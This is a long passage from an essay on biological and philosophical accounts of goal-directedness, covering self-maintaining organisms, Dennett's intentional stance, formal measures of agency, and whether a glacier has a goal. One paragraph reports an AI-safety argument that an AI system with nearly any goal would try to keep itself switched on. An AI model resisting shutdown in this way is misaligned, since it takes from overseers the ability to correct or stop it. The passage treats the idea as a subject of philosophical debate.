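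The number of constraints is a more promising difference between a cell and a flame. The cell makes its own membrane, enzymes and ribosomes, which maintain one another, whereas the flame uses up a wick and wax that it didn't make. But García-Valdecasas (2021) objects in *On the naturalisation of teleology* that some lifeless chemical reactions also produce the substances that speed them up, and so meet the definition of autopoiesis without having any purpose.

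A model in Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, makes it easy to see how little self-maintenance can require. Consider three reactions:

a → b, b → c, c → b

No reaction makes a, so it runs out. After that, b and c keep turning into each other, and if both reactions run equally often, the amount of each stays the same. The pair is therefore self-maintaining by the model's definition, which requires only that all the reactions among a set of substances can run without reducing the amount of any of them. A cycle such as 2a → b and b → a does not meet this definition, because each b takes two units of a to make and turns back into only one, so the supply shrinks.

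Busseniers and colleagues suggest that we can treat each substance as having the goal of persisting, with the reactions that use it up as perturbations and those that make it as actions. That may be useful for modelling how goals could have arisen from chemistry. But it would be strange to conclude that b literally has a goal. Nothing in the pair responds to a shortage, and the pair isn't precarious, since the two substances would keep turning into each other without any upkeep.

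This supports Bich's decision to add regulation. A flame has no part that detects when the wax is running low and slows the burning, whereas a cell has thousands of parts that do comparable things. Regulation relies on a signal similar to the separate one that distinguished the heated room from the cellar, so the self-maintenance account ends up including much of the feedback account. It adds that the system must produce the parts that sense and correct, and must depend on them to exist. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) explain this addition by saying that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave in a stable way, but the norms that govern their persistence have different origins.

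A harder objection to answer, also from García-Valdecasas, is that closure does not determine what ought to happen. When someone blows out a candle, nothing bad has happened to the flame. A cell's death is supposed to be bad for the cell, but it is not obvious how having more constraints and better regulation makes it so. Defenders can reply that being good for the cell simply means helping to maintain the organisation on which all its activities depend. But explaining how a bacterium regulates itself, for example when it digests lactose, probably won't persuade someone who doubts that anything is good or bad for it.

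### Animals that die in reproducing

A Pacific salmon stops eating when it heads back to fresh water. It swims upriver on its energy reserves while its gut wastes away, and it dies soon after spawning. This behavior is hard to explain if the salmon's goal is to maintain itself.

The selection account easily explains the salmon's journey. Salmon that put everything into one spawning left more young than salmon that held back, so the journey is for reproduction, and the death that follows is a side effect. The journey is a serious problem for the self-maintenance account. On that account, organisms use regulation to stay alive, yet the salmon's own regulation switches off its appetite and breaks down its tissues. Death from accident or disease would not cast doubt on an animal's goals in this way.

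One reply is that the organisation that maintains itself is larger than one fish. Cristian Saborido, Mossio and Alvaro Moreno argued in 2011 that reproductive traits have functions because they help to maintain an organisation that extends across generations. On this view, spawning does maintain something, but the goal belongs more to a line of salmon than to a particular salmon, and the selection account was already about lineages. The two accounts would still differ over the chance duplicate, which could found a lineage without any history of selection.

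One could also drop the idea that an organism has a single overriding goal. Bourrat and Barron count both survival and reproduction as goals on which an organism's existence depends. This fits the salmon, but it does not explain why reproduction should matter to an animal that gains nothing from it and may never see its young.

### Whether survival is the only real goal

Freestone, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead argues that only self-perpetuation deserves to be called a goal. He is responding to a claim from AI safety that an AI system with almost any final goal, such as managing someone's schedule, would try to stay switched on in order to achieve it. Freestone thinks survival comes first, because whatever fails to keep itself going disappears before it can achieve anything else, and that other goals appear only as they help with survival. His example is bacteria that glow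 inside a Hawaiian squid. Their light hides the squid's silhouette from predators below, and the squid feeds them sugar. He argues that it would be backward to treat survival as a by-product of the glowing.

Freestone admits that the central claim is tautological, since it amounts to saying that things that persist tend to persist. He also thinks even survival is not a goal in the full sense. The larger problem is that a condition for reaching a goal need not be the goal itself. A novelist has to stay alive to finish her book, but that doesn't mean she is writing to stay alive, and she needs to survive only until the book is done. A salmon needs to survive only as far as the spawning ground, and a torpedo destroys itself in reaching its target.

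Lasting is also different from aiming to last. If lasting were enough to count as pursuing survival, a block of granite would be better at it than any squirrel. Freestone also lists cases in which living things undermine their own survival. Predators eat so much of their prey that their own numbers crash, a parasite can become so deadly that it dies out with its host, and people build weapons that could destroy them. He gives these as reasons to worry about AI even if he is right, but they also count against the claim that other goals exist only to serve survival.

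Busseniers and colleagues accept that evolved systems have the implicit goal of surviving and reproducing, because selection eliminated those that didn't. But they deny that survival is always the overall goal, since survival can mean different things and be achieved in many ways, and some systems have goals that are independent of their survival or go against it. They suggest that what matters is whether a system's goals fit together and support one another.

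A goal can also persist after it stops serving its original purpose. Barandiaran and Rama describe a migratory bird that heads for its usual breeding ground although a change in climate has made the place useless. They compare it to a musician who trains for years, dreaming of playing in a famous hall that no longer exists. The bird still has a goal, even though arriving will no longer do it any good, because it keeps flying toward the breeding ground and correcting for the wind.

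### Where the recent accounts disagree

Barandiaran and Rama keep self-maintenance as an organism's top goal, but they argue that the body is not the only thing that maintains itself. An animal with a nervous system also has a web of habits and skills that support one another and make up its identity as a behaving thing. Each habit guides behaviour, and the behaviour strengthens the habit. A single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, they write, but a whole web of them can have needs of its own. These needs can conflict with the body's, a problem that a cell never faces. For example, a smoker's habit of going out for a cigarette with friends might be central to who he is and also shorten his life.

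Particular goals come between this overall self-maintenance and the movements of muscles. In one of Barandiaran and Rama's examples, a man at a party wants ginger ale in a particular kind of glass. He can look for the drink in the fridge, the pantry, a shop or a café, trying the next place when one fails. If they all fail, he might settle for something else, because the drink itself was a way of feeling at home at the party.

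They do not regard every attractor as a goal, because then whatever state an animal ended up in would count as success, and the final goal of every living thing would be death. To count as goal-directed, behaviour has to meet three requirements. It must start as an action that depends on the goal, so finding a banknote on the pavement does not turn the walk into a search for banknotes. It must adjust to disturbances and obstacles. And it must end appropriately, which means that the agent moves on after succeeding, and after failing either tries again in a better way, tries something different, or gives up in favour of another goal that makes sense given the rest of its life.

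The requirement about endings is the newest part of the account and makes it stricter than one that requires only persistence and plasticity. A squirrel that buries a nut in soft earth seems to meet it. If the nut rolls out and she pushes it back, she is responding to her failure. Eibl-Eibesfeldt's squirrels are a more doubtful case. If one of them went through all the movements and walked away from a nut in plain view, as though she had finished, her burying would look like what Barandiaran and Rama call blind repetition. On an account based on natural selection, however, the movements are still for hiding food, because selection favoured them.

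Barandiaran and Rama can explain errors without referring to an animal's ancestry. Their main example is a test by the psychologist Jean Piaget, in which an adult repeatedly hides a toy in one place and an infant of eight to twelve months finds it there. When the adult then hides the toy somewhere else while the infant watches, the infant often reaches for the old place after a delay of a few seconds. Barandiaran and Rama describe this as a failure of coordination between a well-practised reach and the search for the toy. This fits experiments they cite, in which infants do much better if they sit for the earlier trials and then stand to search. The infant's reach is a mistake by the standards of her own search, regardless of what selection favoured in her ancestors.

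Bourrat and Barron ask which things could have goals at all. Their thought experiment is to take something out of its place, put it down at random in its normal environment, and ask whether it would maintain itself and reproduce. A gene would not, because it needs to be at the right point in a chromosome for the cell to copy it. Most organs and larger pieces of tissue would also fail, because they need blood vessels in the right places. Many cells would survive for a while, most whole organisms would be fine, and beekeepers move entire hives without much trouble.

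The test allows cells to have goals, whereas Barandiaran and Rama's sensorimotor goals require a nervous system. It also counts against Levin's claim that tissues have goals, although Bourrat and Barron mention flatworms as an exception. Surprisingly, retrotransposons, which are stretches of DNA that carry instructions for the proteins that copy them to other places in the genome, pass within the environment of the cell. A newborn baby set down at a random spot in her town would probably fail, as genes do, because she would die unless somebody picked her up, yet few people would put her in the same class as genes. Bourrat and Barron admit that the choice of environment is partly arbitrary. They claim only that whatever passes is a candidate for having goals in a weak sense, and they leave open whether it represents those goals.

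DiFrisco doubts that this literature adds anything to biology. In 2025 he and Richard Gawne argued that saying an organism did something "because of its agency" is circular. Quanta Magazine also quotes him as saying that we can't test whether organisms devise their own goals unless they can report their states of mind. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work they criticised, replied that agency in her sense can be tested for, because it is a physical outcome of natural processes and involves no conscious desire. The charge of circularity would apply to anyone who explained why squirrels bury nuts only by saying that they have the goal of burying nuts. It has less force against Bich, who treats purposiveness mainly as something to explain.

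### Innate goals without imagination

On the selection account, a squirrel's goal of burying nuts is innate because she inherited the tendency, and the history of selection behind that tendency also explains why burying has a function. Some defenders extend the account to learning, in which an animal repeats an action because of its past results. Learned behaviour can then have a function too, so having a function doesn't make a goal innate.

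The self-maintenance account is mainly about whether a goal is intrinsic. The squirrel's need for food is innate, because she is born with a body that breaks down without it. But on Barandiaran and Rama's view, a goal she picked up last month can be just as much her own if it belongs to the web of habits that she keeps going. Her duplicate in the swamp also tends to bury nuts. This tendency is innate in the sense that the duplicate never learned it, and intrinsic if self-maintenance makes it so, even though she didn't inherit it.

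Neither account requires the squirrel to imagine winter. In the natural selection account, her digging is connected to its result through ancestors that dug and then ate. The self-maintenance account connects them through her body, which food has kept running until now. Caching is slightly harder to explain by self-maintenance, since a buried nut does nothing for the squirrel in October and may never help her if she has a full feeder. A defender of this account might say that caching is still part of how she lives, or that it really is pointless in a garden with a full feeder.

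Some of these writers do give the future a role. López-Díaz and Gershenson define goal-directedness as upkeep that favours the system's own viability, and reserve "agency" for systems whose organisation anticipates possible futures and adjusts how they interact with their surroundings accordingly. Barandiaran and Rama say that goals need not be explicitly encoded, but that what would count as success or failure must shape an action while it is happening. They leave open whether this takes a representation of the future or only a disposition to respond correctly when the time comes.

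## Goals as descriptions made by an observer

An observer who assumes that a squirrel wants to bury a nut will expect her to try another spot when she hits a root, and will usually be right. The observer doesn't need to know anything about her nerves or ancestors to make this prediction. On one view, having a goal just means that people can predict a system well by describing it as pursuing that goal, whether or not anything inside the system represents the outcome.

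### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. An observer who adopts it treats a thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act rationally on them. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett counts anything people can predict this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

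Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with two other strategies. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online introduction, illustrates the physical stance with a rock sliding down a slope, whose path one can calculate from the laws of motion, gravity and friction. In the design stance, people ignore the physics and assume that a thing will work as its makers intended, as they do when they set an alarm clock.

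The choice between these strategies is practical. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes Dennett's remark that some computers are undeniably intentional systems, whether or not any computer has thoughts or desires. A person playing chess against a computer does better to ask which move would be good for the computer than to trace the currents in its circuits.

The stance also works on a thermostat, which may mean it applies too easily. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett spells out such an explanation, in which the thermostat closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would raise it. He contrasts this with an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sights and smells. Physiologists probably won't find anything that all these activities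 share and the animal's other activities lack, so only the goal of getting food unites them. A single mechanism explains what a thermostat does, as with Bennett's chameleon, so talk of its wants adds very little.

### Whether the patterns are real

Dennett argues in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a useful description has to pick up on some order in the world, or it would not keep predicting correctly. He is replying to the objection that he has only explained why people talk about goals, since a description can be useful without being true.

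Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His example is a picture of 900 dots, in which blocks of ten black dots alternate with blocks of ten white ones. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and a list of any dots that break it takes far fewer. If so many dots break the rule that listing them takes 900 bits anyway, the pattern no longer counts as real.

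In the Game of Life, cells switch on and off by one simple rule, and engineers could in principle arrange about ten trillion of them into a computer that plays chess against itself. Anyone who applied the rule to every cell could predict the whole game without error, but would have to work through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who recognised that the cells were playing chess could instead predict White's move by looking for the best one, which would save an enormous amount of work but occasionally give the wrong answer. Even someone who knew the physics completely would therefore need the description in terms of goals to see this pattern easily.

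Dennett points out that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers think they see, only by selling them to others. This is a good reply to the charge that goals are merely in the observer's mind, but it depends on the link between short descriptions and good predictions. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that how data scientists work in practice complicates that link.

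### Triangles that chase each other

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short animated film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle with a flap that opened and closed. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, while nearly all the others described living things, usually people, who fought, hid and chased one another.

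The shapes in the film had no goals, so the film shows that certain movements are enough to make people see goals, even when they know that they are looking at a triangle. Okasha cites later research suggesting that people have this tendency from an early age, and he sees no reason to think that scientists are free of it. The tendency does not prove that goals are always illusions, since people also see faces in clouds and most of the faces they see are real.

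The film is a difficult case for Dennett, because a viewer who thought the large triangle was chasing the small one could probably predict the next few seconds quite well. But if someone drew a wall across the large triangle's path, it would go straight through, because the animators had already fixed its movements, whereas a fox chasing prey would go round. A description of a thing's goal seems to have to predict what the thing would do if circumstances changed, as well as what it does in one recording.

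Observers can also be right about an animal's goal and wrong about how the animal reaches it. Portia spiders make long detours to reach their prey, even when the route takes the prey out of sight. They seem to survey the ground before setting off, as if planning. Okasha reports experiments showing that the spider follows a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view, which happens to lead it along a good route. An observer could therefore correctly predict that the spider would reach its prey, but be mistaken in thinking that it had planned the route.

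### A goal for everything

Economists and AI researchers often represent a goal by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how desirable it is. A system pursues the goal perfectly if it always gets the highest number available. But consider this function:

u(x, a) = 1 if a is what the system actually does in situation x, and 0 otherwise.

An observer can define a function that assigns 1 to whatever a thing does and 0 to anything else it could have done. A stone lying on a shelf scores 1 at every moment, so it maximises this function perfectly. So does everything else, including a broken clock. If being describable as a maximiser were enough for having a goal, everything would have one.

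The function is useless for prediction, because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the system will do. It is like Dennett's dot-by-dot list, which can reproduce any picture without summarising it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) mentions that one can exclude it by penalising complicated utility functions, or by considering only goals that concern something other than the system's own actions.

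### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, take the first approach. They compare two ways of explaining a system's behaviour. A "device" description gives a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An "agent" description gives a goal and assumes that the system pursues it fairly competently. If we start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

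where A is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, assign to the observed behaviour, and D is the same for the device descriptions. In the ideal version, each description has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. A goal that takes 20 more bits to state therefore counts about a million times less. For any system with long and varied behaviour, the trivial function is hopelessly long.

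Orseau and colleagues apply the idea informally to three of Dennett's examples. A thrown stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play well by reacting to the position on the board, without searching through future moves. It is still best described as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is short, while a mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers.

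Their calculations concern a triangle that an experimenter steers around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and what is in front of it. The agent descriptions allow four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon, and some mistakes.

| What the triangle did | Better description | How many times more probable it made the path |
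|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 900 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | Nearly 100,000 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

These judgments are sensible, but they depend on what the observer expects of an agent. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The device description was better under a model in which agents never change goals, but the agent description was much better once occasional changes were allowed.

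Goals attributed by an observer also depend on how much computing the observer can do. With unlimited time, an observer could use a device description that contained a general program for working out what any agent would do. Describing a system as an agent could then save only a limited number of bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow programs too, but this might make everything look like an agent, so they propose a heavier penalty on goals. They accept that their definition of agency is relative, and say so in their paper's subtitle.

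### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott and colleagues start with a particular utility function and ask how much it helps to assume that the system is pursuing it. Because a system may pursue a goal badly, they consider every level of competence, and for each level they make the prediction that assumes as little else as possible. For a single choice among n options, the score is

score = max over β of E[log p_β(a)] − log(1/n)

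where a is the option the system takes, E is the average over what it actually does, and p_β(a) is the predicted probability of that option, which is proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of a). When β is 0, the prediction is that the system chooses at random, and a high β means that it nearly always takes the best option. The second term subtracts what a random guess would achieve.

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives it an 80 per cent chance of doing so, and the average logarithm of that prediction is

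0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess gets ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum, and one that wandered at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident, though one could give its score a minus sign.

A mouse that always turns left, when the cheese is equally likely to be at either end, scores 0 for cheese. But if we let the goal concern the mouse's own movements, it scores 0.69 for turning left, which is the trivial function again. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a system's goals by its own actions. They say, for instance, that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would not be very informative. Their advice doesn't completely solve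 the problem, since the mouse would also score 0.69 for ending up at the left end of the corridor. To find out whether it wants to be there, we would have to move the starting point or block the way.

The score is best understood as a measure of evidence. In one experiment, a program had to reach a target at the edge of a grid without being blown off a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the target from one square to four, the best possible program's score fell, because more ways of moving would have succeeded. But a person may want something easy just as much as something hard. The score is also always 0 for an outcome that the system cannot affect, so a cat waiting at a mousehole in a house without mice would score 0 for catching a mouse, however patiently it waited.

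### The case against measuring goals objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To measure goal-directedness, one must first choose a formal model of the agent, its possible goals and its surroundings.
2. Behaviour does not determine which goal belongs in the model.
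3. The models that researchers can compute leave out much of what shapes real behaviour, especially other agents.
4. Looking inside the system does not settle the matter.
5. So a measurement shows how well a model fits a system, and does not reveal an objective property of the system.

To support the second line, they ask what exactly the mouse wants. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. In their example for the third line, two mice each decide where to go partly by guessing what the other will do. Mouse B may see mouse A walk away from the cheese and wonder whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Modeling this requires modeling B's view of A's view of B, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable unless one assumes in advance that the mice are cooperating or competing.

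The fourth line rests partly on the fact that different mechanisms can produce the same pursuit. Rajcic and Søgaard also think that a goal can depend on things outside the system. A mouse may be looking for cheese although all it has in mind is something yellow. (Whether researchers can find goals inside trained networks is largely an empirical question.)

The third line of argument is the weakest. A calculation can be too hard for anyone to do and still have a right answer, as with the exact weather a month from now. It is hard to tell whether a mouse wants cheese, any food or one particular piece, but experiments can narrow the options. If the mouse ignores olives and runs to a fresh piece of cheddar, it doesn't want just any food, or only the original piece. Some vagueness will remain, as it does with people. A woman who wants dinner by eight may never have decided whether soup would count.

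The best reply accepts the first line but denies that the conclusion follows. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but once we have chosen, the answer does not depend on anyone's opinion. Similarly, once we specify a corridor and the goal of getting cheese, it is a fact that one mouse scores 0.19 and another 0.69. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using such measures as tools if researchers state their assumptions.

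That reply shows that there are objective facts about how well a goal predicts behaviour, but not that there is always one correct goal. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently but both usually predict her behaviour well. When their predictions differ, for example about whether she will order the steak or the lobster, each is sometimes right, and neither can find a way to improve. Donald Davidson compared such rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which describe the same temperature. Dennett thinks the comparison fails because Brown and Jones make different predictions, whereas the two scales give equivalent readings. Yet he holds there may be no further fact about which of them has described what Ella really wants.

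So the objection succeeds against anyone who expects a measure to find the one true goal. But some descriptions are still better than others. Someone who thought Ella went to restaurants to avoid food would lose nearly every bet about her behavior.

### Which statements about goals are facts

Okasha does not think that one verdict fits every statement about goals in biology, and he considers three uses separately.

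In its broadest use, "goal-directed" describes any process that reliably reaches an end, such as a tadpole becoming a frog, a body keeping its temperature steady or a salmon finding its home stream. Okasha doubts that these form a real category. Explaining how a salamander regrows a leg doesn't help explain how a salmon navigates, and biologists outside neuroscience and psychology seldom use the term. Perhaps the processes only seem alike because they remind people of someone trying to do something. He thinks the term could be objectively true of the whole group only if the processes share something internal, such as the inner state he would substitute for Mayr's program.

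Okasha thinks that researchers on animal minds are probably right about some of the wants they attribute to animals. When a predator comes near, a piping plover may drag its wing as if it were broken, and adjust the display to the predator's position and movements. One researcher concluded that the bird wants to lead the predator away from its chicks. If inner representations cause much of human behaviour, Okasha sees every reason to accept that they cause some animal behaviour too, because the nervous systems are so similar. He cites the Portia spider as a reminder that some such attributions are wrong.

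Evolutionary biologists who say that a honeybee eats another worker's eggs because she wants the queen's offspring to be reared are speaking metaphorically. But Okasha thinks the metaphor captures the fact that an animal's traits mostly serve a single end, its reproductive success. When they don't, the metaphor is misleading. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This helps the parasite, which needs to get into a sheep, but it would baffle a biologist who assumed that everything the ant did served the ant's own reproduction.

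Okasha's verdict on the broadest use conflicts with Dennett's approach, because Okasha looks for unity inside the systems while Dennett looks for it in what they do. Okasha allows that Dennett may be right that no sharp line separates real wants from apparent ones, but he says there can still be clear cases of each.

### Whether the observer does the imagining

If a goal is a pattern that makes behaviour easier to predict, a system need not imagine anything to have one. The AlphaGo network has a goal in this sense although it does not look ahead, and so does the spider, although it has no plan. But whoever uses the pattern to make a prediction usually has to think about the outcome. To predict that the squirrel will dig somewhere else, a person has to consider what would get the nut underground. One might conclude that goals require imagination in the observer, though not in the system.

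That conclusion would follow if goals existed only when somebody attributed them. But the observer also has a goal, which is to predict the squirrel. If that goal also existed only because somebody attributed it to him, he would need a second observer, who would need a third. He could attribute the goal to himself, but it is hard to see how he could set out to do that without already having some goal. The view also implies, oddly, that squirrels had no goals in burying nuts until people were there to watch them.

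Dennett avoids both problems, because on his account a pattern is there whether or not anyone describes it. Squirrels' behavior could have been predicted by assuming they wanted nuts long before anyone made such predictions. On this view, a squirrel can have a goal without anyone, including the squirrel, imagining the outcome, and imagination is one possible explanation of the pattern. Dennett thinks that a system can follow sensible rules without representing them, just as a bird's wing fits the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. The older squirrel may still expect winter, but if she does, her expectation is part of how she produces the pattern.

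## Whether a glacier has a goal

A stone that rolls down a hillside stops at the bottom, but a glacier can flow down its valley for thousands of years while its lower end stays in almost the same place. The ice there melts about as fast as new ice arrives. If a few warm decades shorten the glacier and the old climate then returns, the glacier grows back to roughly its old length. A thermostat also restores a certain state after a disturbance, so anyone who thinks a thermostat has a goal but a glacier doesn't has to explain the difference.

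A glacier returns to a certain length, not to the bottom of the valley. Most glaciers that end on land stop partway down, and they advance in cold centuries and retreat in warm ones.

### How a glacier keeps its length

On the upper part of a glacier, some of each winter's snow survives the summer and eventually turns to ice. Lower down, the summer melts all the winter's snow and then some of the ice beneath it. A glacier's mass balance is what it gains minus what it loses. *Minimal Glacier Models* (Oerlemans, 2008) gives two main reasons why the balance improves with height. The air gets 6 or 7 degrees colder with each kilometre, and high ground in the mountains can easily get twice as much rain and snow as the valleys. The equilibrium line is the height at which a year's gain equals the year's loss.

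A glacier's ice flows from the part that gains ice to the part that loses it because the ice deforms under its own weight. Nye (1960), in *The Response of Glaciers and Ice-Sheets to Seasonal and Climatic Changes*, assumed that the flow at each point depends only on the thickness of the ice and the slope of its surface. In the formula in *Transient response of idealized glaciers to climate variations*, doubling the thickness on the same slope makes the flow 32 times as large, given the exponent that glaciologists usually choose for ice.

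Oerlemans's simplest glacier has the same width all the way down, lies on a bed with a constant slope, and has a balance that improves steadily with height. In such a glacier, gains and losses cancel when the average height of the surface equals the height of the equilibrium line. The bed drops by sL over the length of the glacier, so the average height of the surface is b0 + H − sL/2. Setting this equal to E gives

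L = 2(b0 + H − E)/s

where L is the length, b0 the height of the bed at the top, H the mean thickness of the ice, E the height of the equilibrium line and s the slope.

Suppose b0 + H is 4,000 metres, E is 3,500 metres and s is 0.1, a drop of 100 metres in each kilometre. The glacier is then 10 kilometres long. If E rises by 100 metres, which takes about one degree of warming, the glacier shrinks until it is 8 kilometres long.

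The same model shows why the glacier returns to 10 kilometres if the climate stays as it was. A glacier 12 kilometres long would reach onto lower ground, and its average surface would be 100 metres below the equilibrium line. In the wettest coastal climates, the balance worsens by about a metre a year for each 100 metres of descent, so this glacier would lose about a metre a year, averaged over its surface. A glacier 8 kilometres long would gain a metre a year. The further the length is from 10 kilometres, the larger the average gain or loss that brings it back.

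This takes decades. Johannesson, Raymond and Waddington (1989), in *Time-scale for Adjustment of Glaciers to Changes in Mass Balance*, estimate the time from the volume of ice that the glacier has to gain or lose and the rate at which the changed climate adds or removes it. Let the ice be 200 metres thick. To shrink from 10 kilometres to 8, the glacier has to lose 400,000 cubic metres for every metre of its width. The higher equilibrium line removes about 10,000 cubic metres a year, a metre from each of the 10,000 metres of its length, so the estimate is 40 years. A quicker method is to divide the thickness by the yearly melt at the tongue, the glacier's lower end. The tongue was originally 500 metres below the equilibrium line and lost 5 metres a year, and 200 divided by 5 is also 40. (The loss slows as the glacier gets shorter, so after 40 years it has completed only about 60 per cent of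 the retreat.)

These figures are realistic. *Glacier volume response time* (Raper and Braithwaite, 2009) cites estimates from the same formula of 15 to 60 years for glaciers in mild coastal climates, 250 to 1,000 years for ice caps in Arctic Canada, and 3,000 years for the Greenland ice sheet. Oerlemans also compares his formula for length with historical records. Many large valley glaciers have retreated a few kilometres since 1850. The formula implies that warming of half a degree to one degree could have caused this retreat, and he says that about this much warming was observed. Some glaciers, such as Nigardsbreen in Norway, have retreated notably further, probably because of their shape.

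### A glacier that loses its tongue

If an explosion removed the last two kilometres of the glacier, it would slowly grow them back. It would also grow to 10 kilometres if it started as a patch of snow at the top of the valley, or shrink to 10 kilometres if it started as a much longer glacier left over from an ice age. So the glacier is both persistent and plastic, and it has a goal if those two features are enough for one.

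Minsky suggests in *Intentions and Goals* that such cases seem to involve goals because forces, like goals, have a direction, resist being deflected, and persist. This resemblance could lead people to see a goal where there are only forces.

The glacier's persistence is also limited, because it recovers from changes to itself, such as the loss of its tongue, but does not compensate for changes in its surroundings. When the temperature outside the heated room fell by 10 degrees, the temperature inside fell by only one. The glacier is more like a room with no heater, since one degree of warming moves its end state by two kilometres.

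We could describe a goal for the glacier that stays the same when the climate changes, but we could do the same for a marble in a bowl. Someone could reply that the glacier's real goal is to keep its average surface level with the equilibrium line, which a length of 8 kilometres achieves in the warmer climate just as 10 kilometres did before. Similarly, if we tilt the bowl, the marble rolls to the new lowest point, and we could call the lowest point, wherever it is, the marble's goal.

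Tugby is inclined to accept that a system can be goal-directed even if it is not very plastic or persistent, so he could probably accept that a glacier is goal-directed. He also suggests that the water cycle and the rock cycle might well be goal-directed. On his theory, a part of a system has a function if it contributes to the system's goal. If the water cycle has a goal, a glacier might have a function in it, such as storing winter snow until summer, without having a goal of its own.

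It is hard to say what the goal of the water cycle would be, though. Water goes from the sea to the clouds, falls as snow, becomes ice and returns to the sea, and there is no more reason to call one stage the goal than another. If the goal is instead a steady balance between the stages, it is the same kind of goal as a glacier's steady length, so the water cycle can't help us decide whether the glacier has a goal.

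Tugby also thinks that every physical power is directed at an end, as salt's solubility is directed at dissolving, but that goals appear only in more complex systems. On this view, the tendency of ice to flow downhill is directed at something even if the glacier has no goal. This helps explain why the glacier is a difficult case, since people may correctly notice that the ice tends to go somewhere and conclude too quickly that the glacier is trying to get there.

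### Romeo and the wall

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against it and never find a way around, but if a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds another way to reach her. The filings follow a fixed path whether or not it gets them to the magnet, while Romeo has a fixed end and can keep changing his path. James took the choice of means to an end as the mark of a mind.

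In William James's example, iron filings drawn to a magnet stay pressed against a card that blocks them, while Romeo finds a way past a wall to reach Juliet. A glacier looks more like Romeo than the filings do. When a ridge blocks the ice, it thickens until it is high enough to spill through a gap. It can also divide around a peak and rejoin below. It gets past small bumps in its bed because pressure melts a little ice on the uphill side and the water refreezes on the downhill side.

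But ice can do all this without choosing a route. If its flow depends only on thickness and slope, as Nye assumed, ice builds up behind a ridge because more arrives than leaves. This changes the slope of the surface until, in some place, it leads past the ridge, and the ice follows that slope. It would do the same even if the gap it flowed through led only into a deep basin and a slightly higher gap led to the open valley.

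James also contrasted air bubbles, which get stuck under an upturned jar as they rise through water, with a frog, which will swim back down and get out under the rim. Romeo, too, may have to walk away from Juliet at first to reach her. Ice cannot take such a detour. The ice at the base of a glacier can move uphill, out of a hollow in the bed, but only where the glacier's surface slopes down in the same direction.

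The glacier therefore fails James's test. So did most of Hershberger's chicks, which chased a retreating food cup when they could have reached it by walking away. It would be odd to conclude that a hungry chick running after food has no goal. James's test is a good way to find out whether something can choose means, but it is too strict as a test of whether something has a goal.

### Whether anything regulates the ice

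In the heated room, unlike a naturally warm cellar, the thermometer's wire carries a separate signal that controls the heat. A glacier has no such signal to interrupt. When it grows too long, the extra ice melts because it lies in warmer air. No part of the glacier measures the extra length and acts to reduce it.

A possible counterexample comes from the Alps, where people cover parts of some glaciers with white sheets in summer to slow the melting. The sheets interfere with the process that would normally shorten the glacier, but they do it by keeping heat from the ice, which is more like turning off the gas than cutting the wire. Cutting the wire would mean blocking only the information about the glacier's length, without changing the heat or the snowfall, and there is no such information to block.

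The glacier does better on some less demanding conditions, such as Nagel's requirement that the variables be independent. A glacier's length and the height of its equilibrium line are independent in his sense, at least for a while. If the line suddenly rises, the glacier can take decades to shrink to a length the new climate can sustain.

A commenter on *The beginnings of purpose* offers another condition, that a goal tends to move a system or its environment toward a particular "non-equilibrium state". The commenter applies this to whirlpools, and it also seems to cover the glacier, which would eventually melt away without new snow. (The equilibrium in "equilibrium line" is only a balance between a year's gain and loss.) The condition excludes the stone at the bottom of the hill but seems to admit the table-tennis ball floating above a hair dryer, so meeting it is weak evidence of a goal.

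### An ice cap that keeps itself cold

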